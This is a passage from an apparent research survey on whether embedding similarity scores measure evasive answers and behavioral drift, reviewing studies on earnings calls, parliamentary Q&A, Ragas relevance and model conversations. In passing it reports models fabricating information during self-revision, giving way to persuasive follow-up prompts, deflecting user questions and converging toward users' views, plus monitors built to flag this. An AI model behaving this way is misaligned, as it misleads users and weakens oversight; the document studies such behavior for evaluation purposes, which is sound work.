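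The tactics rank in the same order by overlap as by answer length, probably because longer answers repeat more of the question's words. This overlap measure can't be Jaccard similarity, which could hardly reach 0.47 when the answer is more than seven times as long as the question. It is probably closer to the share of the question's words that recur in the answer. Jaccard similarity penalizes long answers because every new word enlarges the denominator, so the 0.68 may understate how well a different word-based score would do.

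Answer length could raise or lower the cosine. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that encoders score a relevant sentence higher alone than with other material around it, apparently because the extra content dilutes the embedding. But a longer answer also has more room to mention the question's subject. If fully evasive answers are often brief refusals, a score that rises with length will separate them from direct answers even if it doesn't measure evasion. Al Nuaimi and colleagues report no AUC for answer length alone, so it is unclear how much of their 0.79 could be due to length.

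### Matching answers to questions

A good answer can also be defined as one that fits its own question better than other questions. "We remain focused on delivering long-term value to shareholders" could follow almost any question on an earnings call, so a reader who saw only that answer could not tell what the analyst had asked.

In *Measuring the Quality of Answers in Political Q&As with Large Language Models*, Alvarez and Morrier (2025) applied this idea to 58,343 exchanges from Question Period in the Canadian House of Commons, where members of parliament question the government. They started with an encoder already trained on 215 million question-answer pairs, mostly from online forums. They trained it further on 5 percent of the exchanges, used 1 percent to choose the training settings, and scored the rest.

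The extra training used the same contrastive objective as InfoNCE, in which the encoder had to pick the right answer to each question from the eight answers in the batch. After training, Alvarez and Morrier measured an answer's quality by its cosine similarity to the question.

A version trained in the opposite direction had to pick the question that belonged to each answer. Its scores correlated at 0.959 with those of the main version, so the direction of training makes little difference to the scores.

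This training treats every answer as a correct match, including the evasive ones. If ministers always answer questions about a scandal with the same talking points, the encoder could learn to match those talking points to those questions. Alvarez and Morrier think this is unlikely to matter much, because the encoder was trained on few exchanges and a real evasion should be hard to connect with its question. The scores before and after the extra training correlated at 0.744, and both sets of scores gave similar main findings.

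Matching questions to their answers is hard. Alvarez and Morrier scored 54,914 exchanges and report that the right answer ranked in the top ten for about 26 percent of questions and in the top hundred for 56 percent. Random ranking would put it in the top ten about 0.02 percent of the time.

To check the scores against human judgment, Alvarez and Morrier labeled 500 exchanges by hand. The average cosine was 0.627 for the 117 full replies, 0.545 for the 194 intermediate replies and 0.433 for the 189 non-replies. Unlike in the earnings calls, intermediate replies scored lower than full ones. The gap between full replies and non-replies is about one standard deviation of all the scores. If each group's scores are normally distributed with that standard deviation, a random full reply would outscore a random non-reply with a probability of about 0.77, close to the 0.79 from the earnings calls.

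Cosines were also higher for longer answers and lower for longer questions. Alvarez and Morrier therefore used a regression to compare political parties at equal question and answer lengths, and their main findings held up. For example, members of the governing party still got more relevant answers than the opposition did. This supports the comparison between parties, but it doesn't establish that full replies would still outscore non-replies of the same length.

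The lower scores for long questions point to a further problem, since a score can reflect the question instead of the answer. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) describes a hypothetical metric that measures only the difficulty of the question, not the answer. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so the metric would correlate with human ratings even though it would give every system the same score. The earnings-call and parliamentary validations all compare answers to different questions, so this effect could explain part of their results. Comparing two answers to the same question avoids the problem.

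### Letting a language model guess the question

An evaluator can show a language model only the answer and ask it what the question was, instead of training an encoder to match questions and answers. The evaluator then compares the guessed question with the original. Two questions are more alike in form and length than a question and an answer.

Al Nuaimi and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet guess the question from the answer, then measured the cosine distance between the guessed question and the real one. The distances were largest for answers that changed the subject, left out what was asked, challenged the premise or shifted the agenda. This improves on counting shared words, because agenda shifting had the highest word overlap with the question but was among the least responsive tactics by this measure. The similarity between guessed and real questions correlated at about 0.66 with the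 plain question-answer cosine, so the two scores are related but not interchangeable. They did not report an AUC for the guessed questions, so it is unclear whether guessing detects evasion better than the plain cosine does.

The best-known version is the answer relevance score in the Ragas toolkit. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, define it as

AR = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(q, qᵢ)

Here q is the embedding of the original question and q₁, …, qₙ are the embeddings of questions a language model generated from the answer. The Ragas documentation page *Response Relevancy* gives the example of a user who asks where France is and what its capital is. If the answer says only that France is in western Europe, the generated questions will all be about location and will be less similar to the original question. In principle, the score can therefore detect a partial answer.

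Es and colleagues tested the Ragas score on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT answered each question twice, once normally and once with the instruction to answer "in an incomplete manner", and human annotators chose the more relevant answer. The score matched their choice in 78 percent of cases. ChatGPT's direct ratings of the answers matched it in 52 percent, although today's models would probably do much better. Because both answers were to the same question, the question's difficulty can't explain the result. This may be the closest existing test of evasion in model-written text, but answers made incomplete on request may differ from those a model gives when it avoids a question.

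Other evaluations of the score contain little evasion. In *ragR* (2026), a version of Ragas for the programming language R, the scores were close to human ratings, but in two of the three experiments the annotators had rated every answer fully relevant. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues, 2024) compared answers that a model wrote after receiving either the right or the wrong passage from technical documents. With one encoder, average answer relevance was 0.78 for the right passage and 0.74 for the wrong one, while a separate score for factual correctness fell from 0.77 to 0.24. A wrong answer can still address the question, so the small drop in relevance isn't necessarily a failure. The choice of encoder is a more practical concern. With the same language model throughout, average relevance for right passages ranged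 from 0.55 to 0.90 depending on the encoder, so a threshold chosen for one encoder could be meaningless for another.

### Does echoing defeat these methods too?

Suppose a user asks, "Will the new tax hurt small firms?" and gets the reply "Whether the new tax will hurt small firms is an important question, and many owners are asking it." The reply contains no answer, but anyone could guess the question from it. An encoder trained to match questions with answers would also match the pair easily. Both versions of the method would therefore fail to detect the evasion, because the reply repeats the question's wording.

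Alvarez and Morrier acknowledge that a reply could pass their test by rephrasing the question without adding information. Their highest-scoring exchange, with a cosine of 0.954, comes close to this. A government member mentioned that injured veterans may receive an average of $4,000 to $6,000 a month and asked for an update on their benefits. The minister repeated the figures and added that some veterans receive more than $10,000. In the second-highest exchange, both speakers referred to a strong mandate to end the "wasteful and ineffective long gun registry". Friendly questions like these are often arranged in advance, so the question and answer may share wording because the same staff prepared both. This could account for part of the governing party's higher scores.

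The earnings calls provide more direct evidence. When Claude guessed the questions, the distances were smallest for direct answers and for restatements, a category of evasive answers. Only 16 of the evasive answers were restatements, so this weakness hardly affected the overall results. It would matter much more for a speaker who often restates questions.

In some versions of the Ragas score, the language model that generates the questions also judges whether the answer is noncommittal. A prompt reproduced in GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy* defines noncommittal answers as "evasive, vague, or ambiguous". In AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, a reimplementation of the score, the result becomes 0 if the model flags the answer as noncommittal every time. This could catch the reply about the tax, but the detection would come from the language model rather than the cosine. An evaluator who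 reports such a score as embedding similarity is partly reporting an LLM's judgment.

Methods that recover the question from the answer can also penalize good answers that don't repeat the question's wording. The Ragas documentation gives a score of 0.917 to "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967" as an answer to a question about the date of the first Super Bowl. "January 15, 1967" would answer the question just as well, but a language model that saw only the date would have little chance of guessing the question. Alvarez and Morrier describe a recognizable link to the question as necessary but not sufficient for a good answer. It isn't necessary for short answers, since "Yes" can fully answer thousands of different questions. Their data largely avoids this problem because ministers rarely answer in one word and the dataset excludes the shortest exchanges.

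### From executives to chatbots

Language models evade questions in at least two ways, and the human evidence applies better to one than to the other. *Blind Refusal* (2026), which tested how models respond to users who want to get around unjust or absurd rules, distinguishes hard refusals from deflections. In a hard refusal, the model declines without engaging with the user's situation, whereas in a deflection it offers sympathy, alternatives or general information at some length, but the user still can't do what they asked about.

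A generic hard refusal should usually have a low cosine similarity to the question, like the generic answers that scored low in the human studies. But a refusal that names the refused task repeats the user's words, which may raise the score.

A chatbot's deflection is more like the intermediate answers in the earnings calls, which had the same median cosine similarity as direct answers. It may be even harder to detect, because executives often dodge a question by promoting something else, while a chatbot can write several paragraphs on the user's topic without telling the user what they wanted to know.

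For factual questions, similarity may also depend on whether a reply mentions the likely answer. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight encoders used for search and found that they favor passages containing the answer the encoder itself predicts, even when the passage states the wrong relation. A sentence about Marie Curie visiting Warsaw could therefore score well for the question "Where was Marie Curie born?" because it mentions Warsaw, although it doesn't say she was born there. This bias might help an evaluator separate replies that name the expected answer from replies that name no answer, but it would also raise the scores of replies that mention the answer without committing to it.

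Better labels for human evasion are becoming available, such as those in *EvasionBench* (2026), a large benchmark built from earnings calls. For chatbots, a more informative test would take one question and compare a full answer, a short answer, a refusal and an on-topic deflection, each written with and without restating the question. If restating the question raises the cosine similarity more than answering it does, the score is unsuitable for detecting evasion in that chatbot's replies.

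## Does distance between embeddings measure drift?

Embedding distance can show that a model's text has changed, but it rarely shows what has changed. Researchers have built several drift scores from it, and all of them can rise when a model gives the same answer in different words. In one experiment that also tested behavior directly, more than half of the explanations that had moved far from the original came with code that still solved the original task. The best evidence that distance measures drift comes from long conversations between language models, where distance closely followed ratings of meaning, but it followed ratings of topic almost as closely.

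### Four reasons for a rising distance

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, and it replies "Ask your pharmacist before you combine them." An evaluator uses this reply as the baseline and compares later replies with it.

| What changed | Later reply | Jaccard similarity with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | "See a doctor if your hay fever persists." | 0.07 |
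| Wording | "Talk to a medical professional first." | 0 |
| Style | "Hi there! Please ask your pharmacist before you combine them, okay?" | 0.64 |
| Behavior | "No need to ask your pharmacist before you combine them." | 0.70 |

Only the last reply is drift in the sense most evaluators care about, because the chatbot has stopped sending the user to an expert. It also shares the most words with the baseline. The earlier tests of negation suggest that a neural encoder might place it closest to the baseline as well.

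Whether a change in style counts as a change in behavior depends on what the model is used for. If a hospital requires its chatbot to be formal, the third reply is drift too. The evaluator has to decide this in advance, because it can't be determined from the distance alone.

A drift score is more informative if its design rules out harmless explanations. Asking the same question each time removes most changes of topic, but changes of wording and style are harder to remove.

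### Asking the same question again

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, simulated conversations between two language models, one of which played a client with an assigned persona, such as an anxious 40-year-old teacher with a legal problem. To see whether the client stayed in character, they asked it three questions before the conversation and again at set turns during it: what values guided its decisions "in this situation", how it coped with stress, and what motivated it at this stage of life. A separate copy of the client answered them, so the questions did not disturb the conversation. If A₀ is the answer before the conversation, Aₜ the answer at turn t, and E the encoder, then

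drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

Repeating the questions rules out most changes of topic, although "this situation" may refer to something different by turn 20. The wording and style of the answers can still change. Luo and Laban justify the score by assuming that paraphrasing a text barely changes its embedding, but Frank and Afli's results for faithful rewrites cast doubt on this. Luo and Laban removed most random rewording by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0. However, the growing conversation can still affect how the model phrases an answer.

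They used the score to test a remedy for role confusion, which occurs when one model takes over its partner's role, such as when the client starts giving advice. The remedy labels every earlier message as the model's own or its partner's. Compared with an ordinary transcript, it reduced drift by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and the question.

Human annotators also looked for role confusion directly. With the ordinary transcript, they found it in 82 percent of the conversations they checked between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, 41 percent for DeepSeek and 19 percent for Qwen. With the new labels, they found none. The new labels therefore changed behavior, and the drift score fell, as it should have. It fell most for GPT-4o-mini, by an average of 0.032, but by about 0.024 for both DeepSeek and Qwen, although role confusion had been twice as common with DeepSeek. Three pairings are too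 few to show whether a larger distance means a larger change in behavior.

Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, varied the wording of the prompt instead of the time. Their score, Prompt-Based Semantic Shift (PBSS), is the distance between a model's replies to two paraphrases of the same request. For prompts pᵢ and pⱼ, a model f and an encoder s,

D(pᵢ, pⱼ) = 1 − cos(s(f(pᵢ)), s(f(pⱼ)))

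They tested nine models on ten kinds of task, including medical guidance and policy explanations. The mean score ranged from 0.42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.65 for GPT-Neo-1.3B, an older model that often repeats itself or strays from the topic, so even the most consistent model's replies were far apart on average.

It is unclear how much of this distance comes from the paraphrasing. PBSS sets the distance between a prompt and itself to 0, but the researchers ran the models at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.3, and at 1.3 two replies to the same prompt would usually differ. Subtracting the distance between such replies would show what the paraphrase adds. Some of the paraphrases also made the request more casual or placed it in a new scenario, so a model that sensibly matches the casual tone gets a higher drift score.

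Li and colleagues write that PBSS "does not evaluate what models say, but how they say it". By that description, it measures wording and style, and a high score is not evidence that a diagnosis or recommendation has changed. They still propose it as a screening tool for medical use. They also found that three encoders ranked the models in much the same order, and conclude that PBSS captures a real property of the models. It probably does, but that property could be how much each model varies its phrasing. The three encoders, two sizes of MiniLM and all-mpnet-base-v2, are closely related and probably sensitive to wording in similar ways.

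### Adding a word score to the cosine

Measuring changes of wording separately seems like an obvious improvement. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, did so in a monitor for models that repeatedly revise their own answers. They had Qwen3-8B revise its answers to 189 coding, mathematics and factual tasks for up to 20 cycles, and compared each revision with the first answer. Their Goal Drift Index (GDI) is a weighted sum of four terms:

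GDI = 0.38·Δ_semantic + 0.12·Δ_lexical + 0.21·Δ_structural + 0.29·Δ_distributional

- Δ_semantic is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the two answers, divided by 2.
- Δ_lexical is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their word frequencies, scaled to run from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no shared words.
- Δ_structural is the average relative change in features such as length and number of lines, with each change capped at 1.
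- Δ_distributional is the Wasserstein distance between the baseline embeddings and recent ones, which is the average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other.

Because the task stays the same, GDI rules out most changes of topic. But it adds the lexical term, so rewording counts twice, once through the cosine and again through the lexical term. A control for wording would instead remove the part of the distance that rewording explains.

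Suppose a revision keeps the meaning of an answer but changes its words and layout. The cosine is 0.7, and the lexical, structural and distributional terms are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. GDI is then 0.057 + 0.096 + 0.126 + 0.058, or about 0.34, close to the average of 0.335 in the actual experiment. Another revision only inserts "not", which reverses the answer but leaves the cosine at 0.96 and the other terms at 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02. Its GDI is about 0.02.

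The terms have different ranges, so the large weight on the semantic term doesn't support Sahoo and colleagues' inference that drift comes mainly from changes in meaning. Two unrelated texts with a cosine of 0 add only 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.19 through the semantic term, while a thorough change of layout can add 0.21.

The weights have some basis in human judgment, since the researchers fitted them to expert labels of whether an answer had drifted. But the sample was small, and the paper gives its size as six tasks in one place and 18 in another.

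The results also allow a rough comparison between GDI and behavior. On the factual tasks, the model broke the researchers' rules 170 times, mostly by fabricating information or sounding too certain. It broke none on the coding and mathematics tasks. Average GDI was slightly higher for the factual tasks (0.354, against 0.320 and 0.330) but still well below the alarm threshold of 0.44. Scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.12, which is larger than the differences between the averages.

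Distance from the baseline also doesn't distinguish improvement from decline. The quality of the code rose from 0.672 to 0.795 over the revisions, and replacing a wrong program with a correct one moves the answer away from the baseline too.

### Averaging over many posts

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI agents. They wanted to know whether agents change as they take part. For each agent with at least ten posts, they split the posts into an earlier and a later half, averaged the all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings in each half, and computed

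D = 1 − cos(c_early, c_late)

Agents on Moltbook choose their own topics, so a large D could reflect any of the four kinds of change. Averaging removes some of the effect of wording specific to single posts, but not the effect of a lasting change in vocabulary.

Drift was modest on the whole and smaller for agents with more posts. Li and colleagues suggest that active agents settle into a consistent persona early on. The arithmetic of averages could produce the same pattern without any difference in behavior. Let m be the average cosine between two posts by the same agent, and k the number of posts in each half. For an agent that never changes, the expected distance is roughly

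D ≈ 1 − m / (m + (1 − m)/k)

because each average keeps some of the chance variation between posts. With m = 0.3, an unchanging agent scores about 0.32 if it has ten posts and 0.04 if it has 100. The researchers mention that small samples may make less active agents look more variable, but they did not compare D with a baseline. Assigning each agent's posts to the two halves at random would provide one.

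Two of their other tests do have baselines. In one, they compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards, to see whether the later ones were more similar to that post. They repeated this with random posts from the same day to control for subjects that were popular at the time. The agents moved no closer to the posts they had commented on than to the random ones. In the second test, agents did not move toward their own most popular posts either. Both results held for embeddings and for n-grams, which are short sequences of words.

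The agents therefore probably did not pick up much of the subject matter or vocabulary of the posts they discussed. But the researchers' conclusion that agents show "profound individual inertia" goes further than this. These tests could miss a complete change of mind, because an agent that wrote "Agents should have rights" before an exchange and "Agents should not have rights" after it would hardly move on either measure.

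### New explanations for the same code

Programming tasks let researchers compare distance with behavior, because running a program shows what it does. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, altered 50 problems from the programming site LeetCode step by step. In one series of up to ten edits, they replaced ordinary words with obscure technical terms. For example, a problem about counting segments of "non-space characters" was changed to refer to "glyphs", then "phonemes", then "morphemes". Counting segments made of morphemes would require analyzing language, but all six models kept writing code that split the text at the spaces.

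For the three reasoning models, the researchers also embedded the explanation that came with each program and measured its cosine distance from the explanation for the unaltered problem. They say that explanations more than about 0.30 apart are noticeably different to a human reader. More than half of the explanations at a distance of 0.30 or more came with code that still passed the tests for the original problem.

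This figure should be compared with the models' overall pass rate, because distance could still be useful if nearly all the explanations that stayed close came with unchanged behavior. The overall rate was roughly 50 percent under similar conditions, so an explanation that had moved far was about as likely as any other to come with passing code. This suggests that distance carried little information about whether the program had changed.

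The prompt's wording probably accounts for some of the movement. One model's explanation of the segments problem repeated the original definition and added "(morphemes)". Before any jargon appeared, replacing a descriptive function name with a neutral one already moved the median explanation by about 0.24.

Distances between prompts did no better. Ismailov and Asanova combined embedding distances with other measures into a score for how far an edit had shifted a problem's meaning. In the jargon series, code was more likely to pass the original tests when this score was higher. The models seem to have ignored the strangest terms and solved the familiar problem.

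A model's behavior can change even if its code still passes the original tests, because two different programs can pass the same tests. The original solution may also have remained correct for some of the edited problems, and the proportion is uncertain because there were only 50 problems. Still, the tests measure behavior independently of how the model phrases its explanation, and an evaluator who relied on the embeddings would have reported drift in many cases where the tests detected none.

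### Ratings of meaning and topic

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that distance can follow meaning, in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. They let three copies of a model talk to each other without a set topic for 1,000 rounds, with three runs for each of five models. They embedded the text in blocks of ten rounds and measured each block's distance from the first block in its run. Over the last 500 rounds, the distance averaged only 0.192. They concluded that such conversations stay within a narrow range of ideas, even as new words keep appearing.

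They then checked their assumption about what the distances measured. Two other language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rated 200 pairs of blocks for similarity of overall meaning, from 1 to 5, and overlap in topic, from 1 to 3. The raters were told not to rely mainly on shared wording, and were not shown the distances or which model had written the text. The rank correlation between distance and similarity of meaning was −0.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.72 for Claude Opus 5. The two models' ratings also agreed well.

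These correlations are much stronger than the roughly −0.2 for Frank and Afli's rewrites, probably in large part because nearly all of those rewrites kept the meaning, while the 200 pairs covered the whole range of distances in the data. Distance may work well for separating related conversations from unrelated ones but poorly for separating faithful rewrites from slightly altered ones.

The correlations with topic overlap were −0.75 and −0.73. For Claude Opus 5, distance tracked topic as closely as it tracked meaning. The check supports using distance to detect when conversations are about different topics, but it can't show that distance reflects different positions on the same topic. It also didn't include a word-based score, so it is unclear how well shared vocabulary alone would have predicted the ratings.

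The choice of pairs also means that the check provides little evidence about drift, which is a change within a single run. The researchers pooled all 1,500 blocks from the 15 runs, which gives 1,124,250 possible pairs. Only 74,250 of these, or 6.6 percent, come from the same run, so a sample of 200 would contain about 13 of them. The other pairs compare separate conversations, most of them by different models, which can differ in topic, vocabulary and style at once.

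The growing vocabulary does not show that the encoder was responding to something other than words, because the total number of distinct words grows whenever a text gets longer. Kong and colleagues calculated that drawing words at random from each run's overall word frequencies would give 3,382 distinct words after 500 rounds, compared with 3,572 in the real conversations. New words did appear about twice as often as expected in the last 200 rounds, but the total does not show how much the words in any later block overlapped with those in the first block, and these were the blocks compared using embeddings.

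Two of the researchers' experiments produced incoherent text, but the embedding distance rose in one and fell in the other. In the one where it fell, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the total vocabulary of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, about 36-fold and made much of its text incoherent. Its average distance from the first block dropped from 0.15 to 0.02, so an evaluator who saw only the distance would have concluded that the model was extremely stable.

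In the other experiment, Kong and colleagues trained a model to produce more diverse text. Its runs ended up repeating meaningless strings, and the distance between runs rose because each run repeated different ones. None of the other interventions reliably increased that distance. Because they had read the transcripts, they did not count this intervention as a success.

### Predicting when a model will give way

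A distance could also be useful as a warning sign, even if it does not measure drift. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied conversations in which a model first answers a question correctly and then receives up to eight follow-up prompts designed to change its answer, such as appeals to emotion or to expert opinion. They used survival analysis, a set of methods for predicting the time until an event occurs, to predict when the model would give its first wrong answer.

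One predictor was the cosine distance between consecutive user prompts. Sudden jumps between prompts were associated with a much higher risk of failure. For GPT-4o, the estimated hazard ratio was about 4.7, meaning that the risk of failure at a given turn was about 4.7 times as high for each one-unit increase in distance.

This is evidence that embedding distance can help predict a change in behavior, but this distance is between the user's prompts, not the model's replies. The follow-up prompts came from eight fixed templates, so the distance between two consecutive prompts depends heavily on which templates the researchers used and in what order. If one template is unusually persuasive and also unusually worded, distance will predict failure because it identifies the template. The predictors included the subject, the difficulty and the model, but not the type of follow-up.

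The researchers also built a monitor that raises an alert when the estimated risk is high, and tested it on 140 conversations, 88 of which ended in a wrong answer. It raised an alert before the failure in 76 percent of those 88, and in 19 percent of the other 52. For a simpler monitor that used only a threshold on drift, the figures were 62 and 32 percent. Overall, 63 percent of the conversations failed, compared with about 77 percent of those flagged by the simpler monitor and 87 percent of those flagged by the full monitor. Drift in the prompts helped predict failure, but much of the full monitor's advantage came from the other information and the survival model.

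Li and colleagues also report that cumulative drift, the sum of all the jumps so far, protects against failure, and they suggest that language models adapt to a gradually shifting conversation. But this sum grows with every turn, so longer conversations accumulate more drift. In the statistical models that summarize each conversation with a single total, this could make drift look protective even if it had no effect. They also report that the conversations with the most cumulative drift fail sooner, after a median of 4.2 rounds compared with more than 7.8 for the low-risk group.

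### Convergence toward the user

Drift can also mean movement toward something. In their voice experiment, for example, Frantzi and colleagues took GPT-4o's convergence toward its users as a possible sign of affirmation.

Here a control for shared wording could change the interpretation. Suppose the average distance between the model and its users falls from 0.60 early in the conversations to 0.50 late in them. An evaluator then sorts the model's turns by how many words they share with the user's:

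| | Early distance | Late distance | Share of early turns | Share of late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few shared words | 0.65 | 0.65 | 75% | 25% |
| Many shared words | 0.45 | 0.45 | 25% | 75% |
| All turns | 0.60 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |

In this invented example, distance does not fall among turns with similar overlap. The whole decline comes from the model reusing the user's words more often. The model might be agreeing more, or the conversation might have settled on one issue, such as equal pay, that both speakers need the same terms to discuss. Distance would fall in the same way if the model spent the second half of the conversation disputing the user's claims about pay.

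If distance fell within both groups instead, shared words could not fully explain the drop. The model might have adopted the user's position, or moved to the user's subtopic while using synonyms. Distinguishing these possibilities would require labeling the stance of each reply.

Shared wording might not be a confound if people feel affirmed when a chatbot borrows their phrases, even when it disagrees with them. That hypothesis is reasonable, but counting shared words would test it more directly than comparing embeddings, and the result would concern how the model talks to its users, not whether it gives in to them.

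## How can one test whether a score only reflects word overlap?

The most direct test uses replies in which behavior and wording vary independently, to show which one changes the score. Two easier checks come before this test and need no labels. One computes a simple word-based score for the same texts, and the other scores each reply against a prompt it did not answer. Human labels and other measures of the behavior come after the direct test. An evaluator can also adjust for word overlap statistically, but this can remove a real effect or leave a false one.

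### Start with a word-based score

The evaluator computes a lexical score, such as Jaccard similarity or the cosine between TF-IDF vectors, for every pair of texts that has an embedding score. If the lexical score separates agreeing from disagreeing replies as well as the embedding score does, the comparison gives no evidence that the encoder adds anything beyond word matching.

*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* reports both TF-IDF similarity and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 cosine similarity. Sixteen language models wrote replies to fill one speaker's turns in human dialogues, so each reply had a human counterpart at the same point. By both measures, all sixteen models stayed closer to the preceding turn than people did, which word reuse alone could explain. The study also compared eight models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to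 follow requests. Embedding similarity was higher after tuning in all eight cases, but TF-IDF similarity was higher in four and lower in four. Shared words, at least as TF-IDF counts them, therefore can't account for the whole rise in embedding similarity, though synonyms or a closer focus on the topic could.

Cosines and lexical scores have different ranges, so it helps to put them on a common scale. Feng, Mohd Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *When Respondents Are Scarce*, did this for a questionnaire with 38 items on nine topics. They wanted to know whether the items grouped by topic because of their meaning or their wording, and computed

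contrast = (mean similarity within topics − mean similarity between topics) / standard deviation of all similarities

The contrast was 1.056 with an encoder's embeddings and 0.876, or 83 percent as large, with a similarity predicted only from surface features such as shared words, shared character sequences and length. An evaluator of chatbots could measure the contrast between agreeing and disagreeing replies once with the cosine and once with a lexical score. If the lexical contrast were nearly as large as the cosine contrast, the cosine might mostly reflect word overlap. A much smaller lexical contrast is harder to interpret, because a crude lexical score will also produce one.

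Lexical scores also depend on their settings. *Finding Common Ground* (Kumar, Swaminathan Xavier Prince and colleagues, 2026) used TF-IDF to compare the vocabulary of users of the social network Bluesky, excluding words that more than a certain share of users had written. Raising that limit from 20 to 60 percent increased the average similarity of two users on the same recommendation list from 0.073 to 0.122. Such users remained about twice as similar as comparable strangers, so the main comparison held. An evaluator should likewise check that a conclusion holds under different settings.

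### Pair each reply with a different prompt

A prompt-response similarity of 0.6 means little unless one knows how the same reply scores with prompts it did not answer. For reply i, the evaluator can compute

gain = cos(promptᵢ, replyᵢ) − average of cos(promptⱼ, replyᵢ)

where the prompts j come from other conversations. The subtraction removes whatever makes the reply similar to prompts in general, such as its length, the model's usual style, or an encoder that gives every pair a high score.

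*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* counted how often a reply reused grammatical patterns from the preceding turn, and compared this with reuse from turns in unrelated conversations. Instruction tuning multiplied the odds of reuse by 1.56. But tuned models also shared more patterns with unrelated turns, and the increase from an unrelated turn to the actual preceding turn was smaller for them than for untuned models. Their replies contained more grammatical structure, which gave them more chances to match any turn, so the higher odds do not show stronger imitation of the user. With the amount of structure held constant, tuning multiplied the odds of reuse by 0.60.

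The study did not run this baseline for its embedding and TF-IDF scores, and it warns that those scores mix accommodation to the speaker with "topical echoing". It also drew only one unrelated turn per reply. Averaging over many unrelated turns would make the baseline steadier with almost no extra work.

Random pairs can mislead if they differ from the real ones in other ways. Kumar and colleagues first tried a standard method that reshuffles which users appear on which recommendation lists. By that baseline, people who shared one or two lists seemed to have less vocabulary in common than chance would predict. This happened because only people on many lists often ended up together after the reshuffle, and such people post more, which gives them more vocabulary in common with anyone. When Kumar and colleagues instead drew strangers who were on similar numbers of lists, the below-chance result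 disappeared. For chatbots, the replacement prompts should match the originals in length, subject and type of request.

Matching the subject of the comparison prompt to that of the real prompt matters most, because otherwise the real prompt shares both topic and wording with the reply. To test whether the reply agrees with the real prompt, the evaluator can use a comparison prompt that takes the opposite view. A reply that endorses "The new tax will hurt small firms" should be closer to that sentence than to "The new tax will help small firms." The two prompts differ in only one word, so most of the overlap cancels. The comparison can still fail if a reply repeats "hurt" while rejecting the claim.

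A related check shuffles the labels instead of the prompts. Feng and colleagues reassigned the topic labels 5,000 times and found that the real contrast was 9.58 standard deviations above the shuffled average for the encoder's embeddings and 7.30 for surface features alone. Both results are very strong evidence of a real pattern, so this kind of test can't show whether the pattern comes from meaning or wording.

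### Cross behavior with overlap

To separate word overlap from agreement, the evaluator prepares four replies to each prompt in a set. One agrees and reuses the prompt's words, one agrees in different words, one disagrees and reuses the prompt's words, and one disagrees in different words. The replies should be about equally long. Because all four answer the same prompt, differences in topic can't affect the comparison.

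The following mean cosines are invented:

| | Echoes the prompt | Rewords it |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Disagrees | 0.86 | 0.66 |

Echoing raises the score by 0.20 and agreeing raises it by 0.04, and neither effect depends on the other. The score does respond to agreement, but wording affects it five times as much.

Now suppose an evaluator uses this score to compare two models. Model A echoes in 80 percent of its replies and agrees in 50 percent. Model B echoes in 20 percent and agrees in 80 percent. If echoing and agreement are independent within each model, the average scores are

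A: 0.66 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.84

B: 0.66 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.04 ≈ 0.73

Model A scores higher although model B agrees with its users far more often. Even a larger difference in agreement could not have reversed this ranking, because the difference in echoing adds 0.12 to A's lead, while always agreeing raises a model's score by only 0.04 compared with never agreeing.

The evaluator can use the four means to recompute each model's average as if both models had echoed in half of their replies. This gives 0.780 for A and 0.792 for B, which is the correct order, but the difference is now so small that ordinary noise could easily hide it.

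Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, applied the same design to neurons inside language models. Researchers often assume that a neuron that responds to both "lender" and "riverside" is storing two unrelated concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa suspected that it might just be responding to the word "bank". They paired sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither, and measured how similar the neurons' activity was. In all nine models, sharing a word in different senses produced more similarity than sharing a meaning in different words. For the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosines were 0.117 and 0.076. This is evidence about the internal activity of language models and not about sentence encoders, but their summary measure works for either. In terms of the table above, it is

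R = (disagrees, echoes − agrees, rewords) / (agrees, echoes − disagrees, rewords)

R is 1 if only wording matters, 0 if wording and behavior matter equally, and −1 if only behavior matters. For the invented scores, R is (0.86 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.66), or about 0.67. For LLaMA-2-70B, it was 0.45.

R has this interpretation only if the two effects are additive, meaning that echoing adds the same amount to the score in agreeing and disagreeing replies. Ait Hou and Hwa found only small departures from additivity. An evaluator can check this by computing (0.90 − 0.70) − (0.86 − 0.66), which is 0 here. If the result is large, the evaluator should report the four means separately.

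Hard triplets contain only two of the four kinds of reply, the ones in which wording and stance conflict. They show whether wording or stance has the larger effect on the score. The full table also shows the size of each effect, which an evaluator needs to predict how the score will behave for a particular model.

### Check against human labels

Replies written to fill four cells are artificial, so the next step is to label a sample of real ones. The annotators should judge the behavior without seeing the scores. At least two people should label each reply, because their disagreement limits how closely any score can match the labels.

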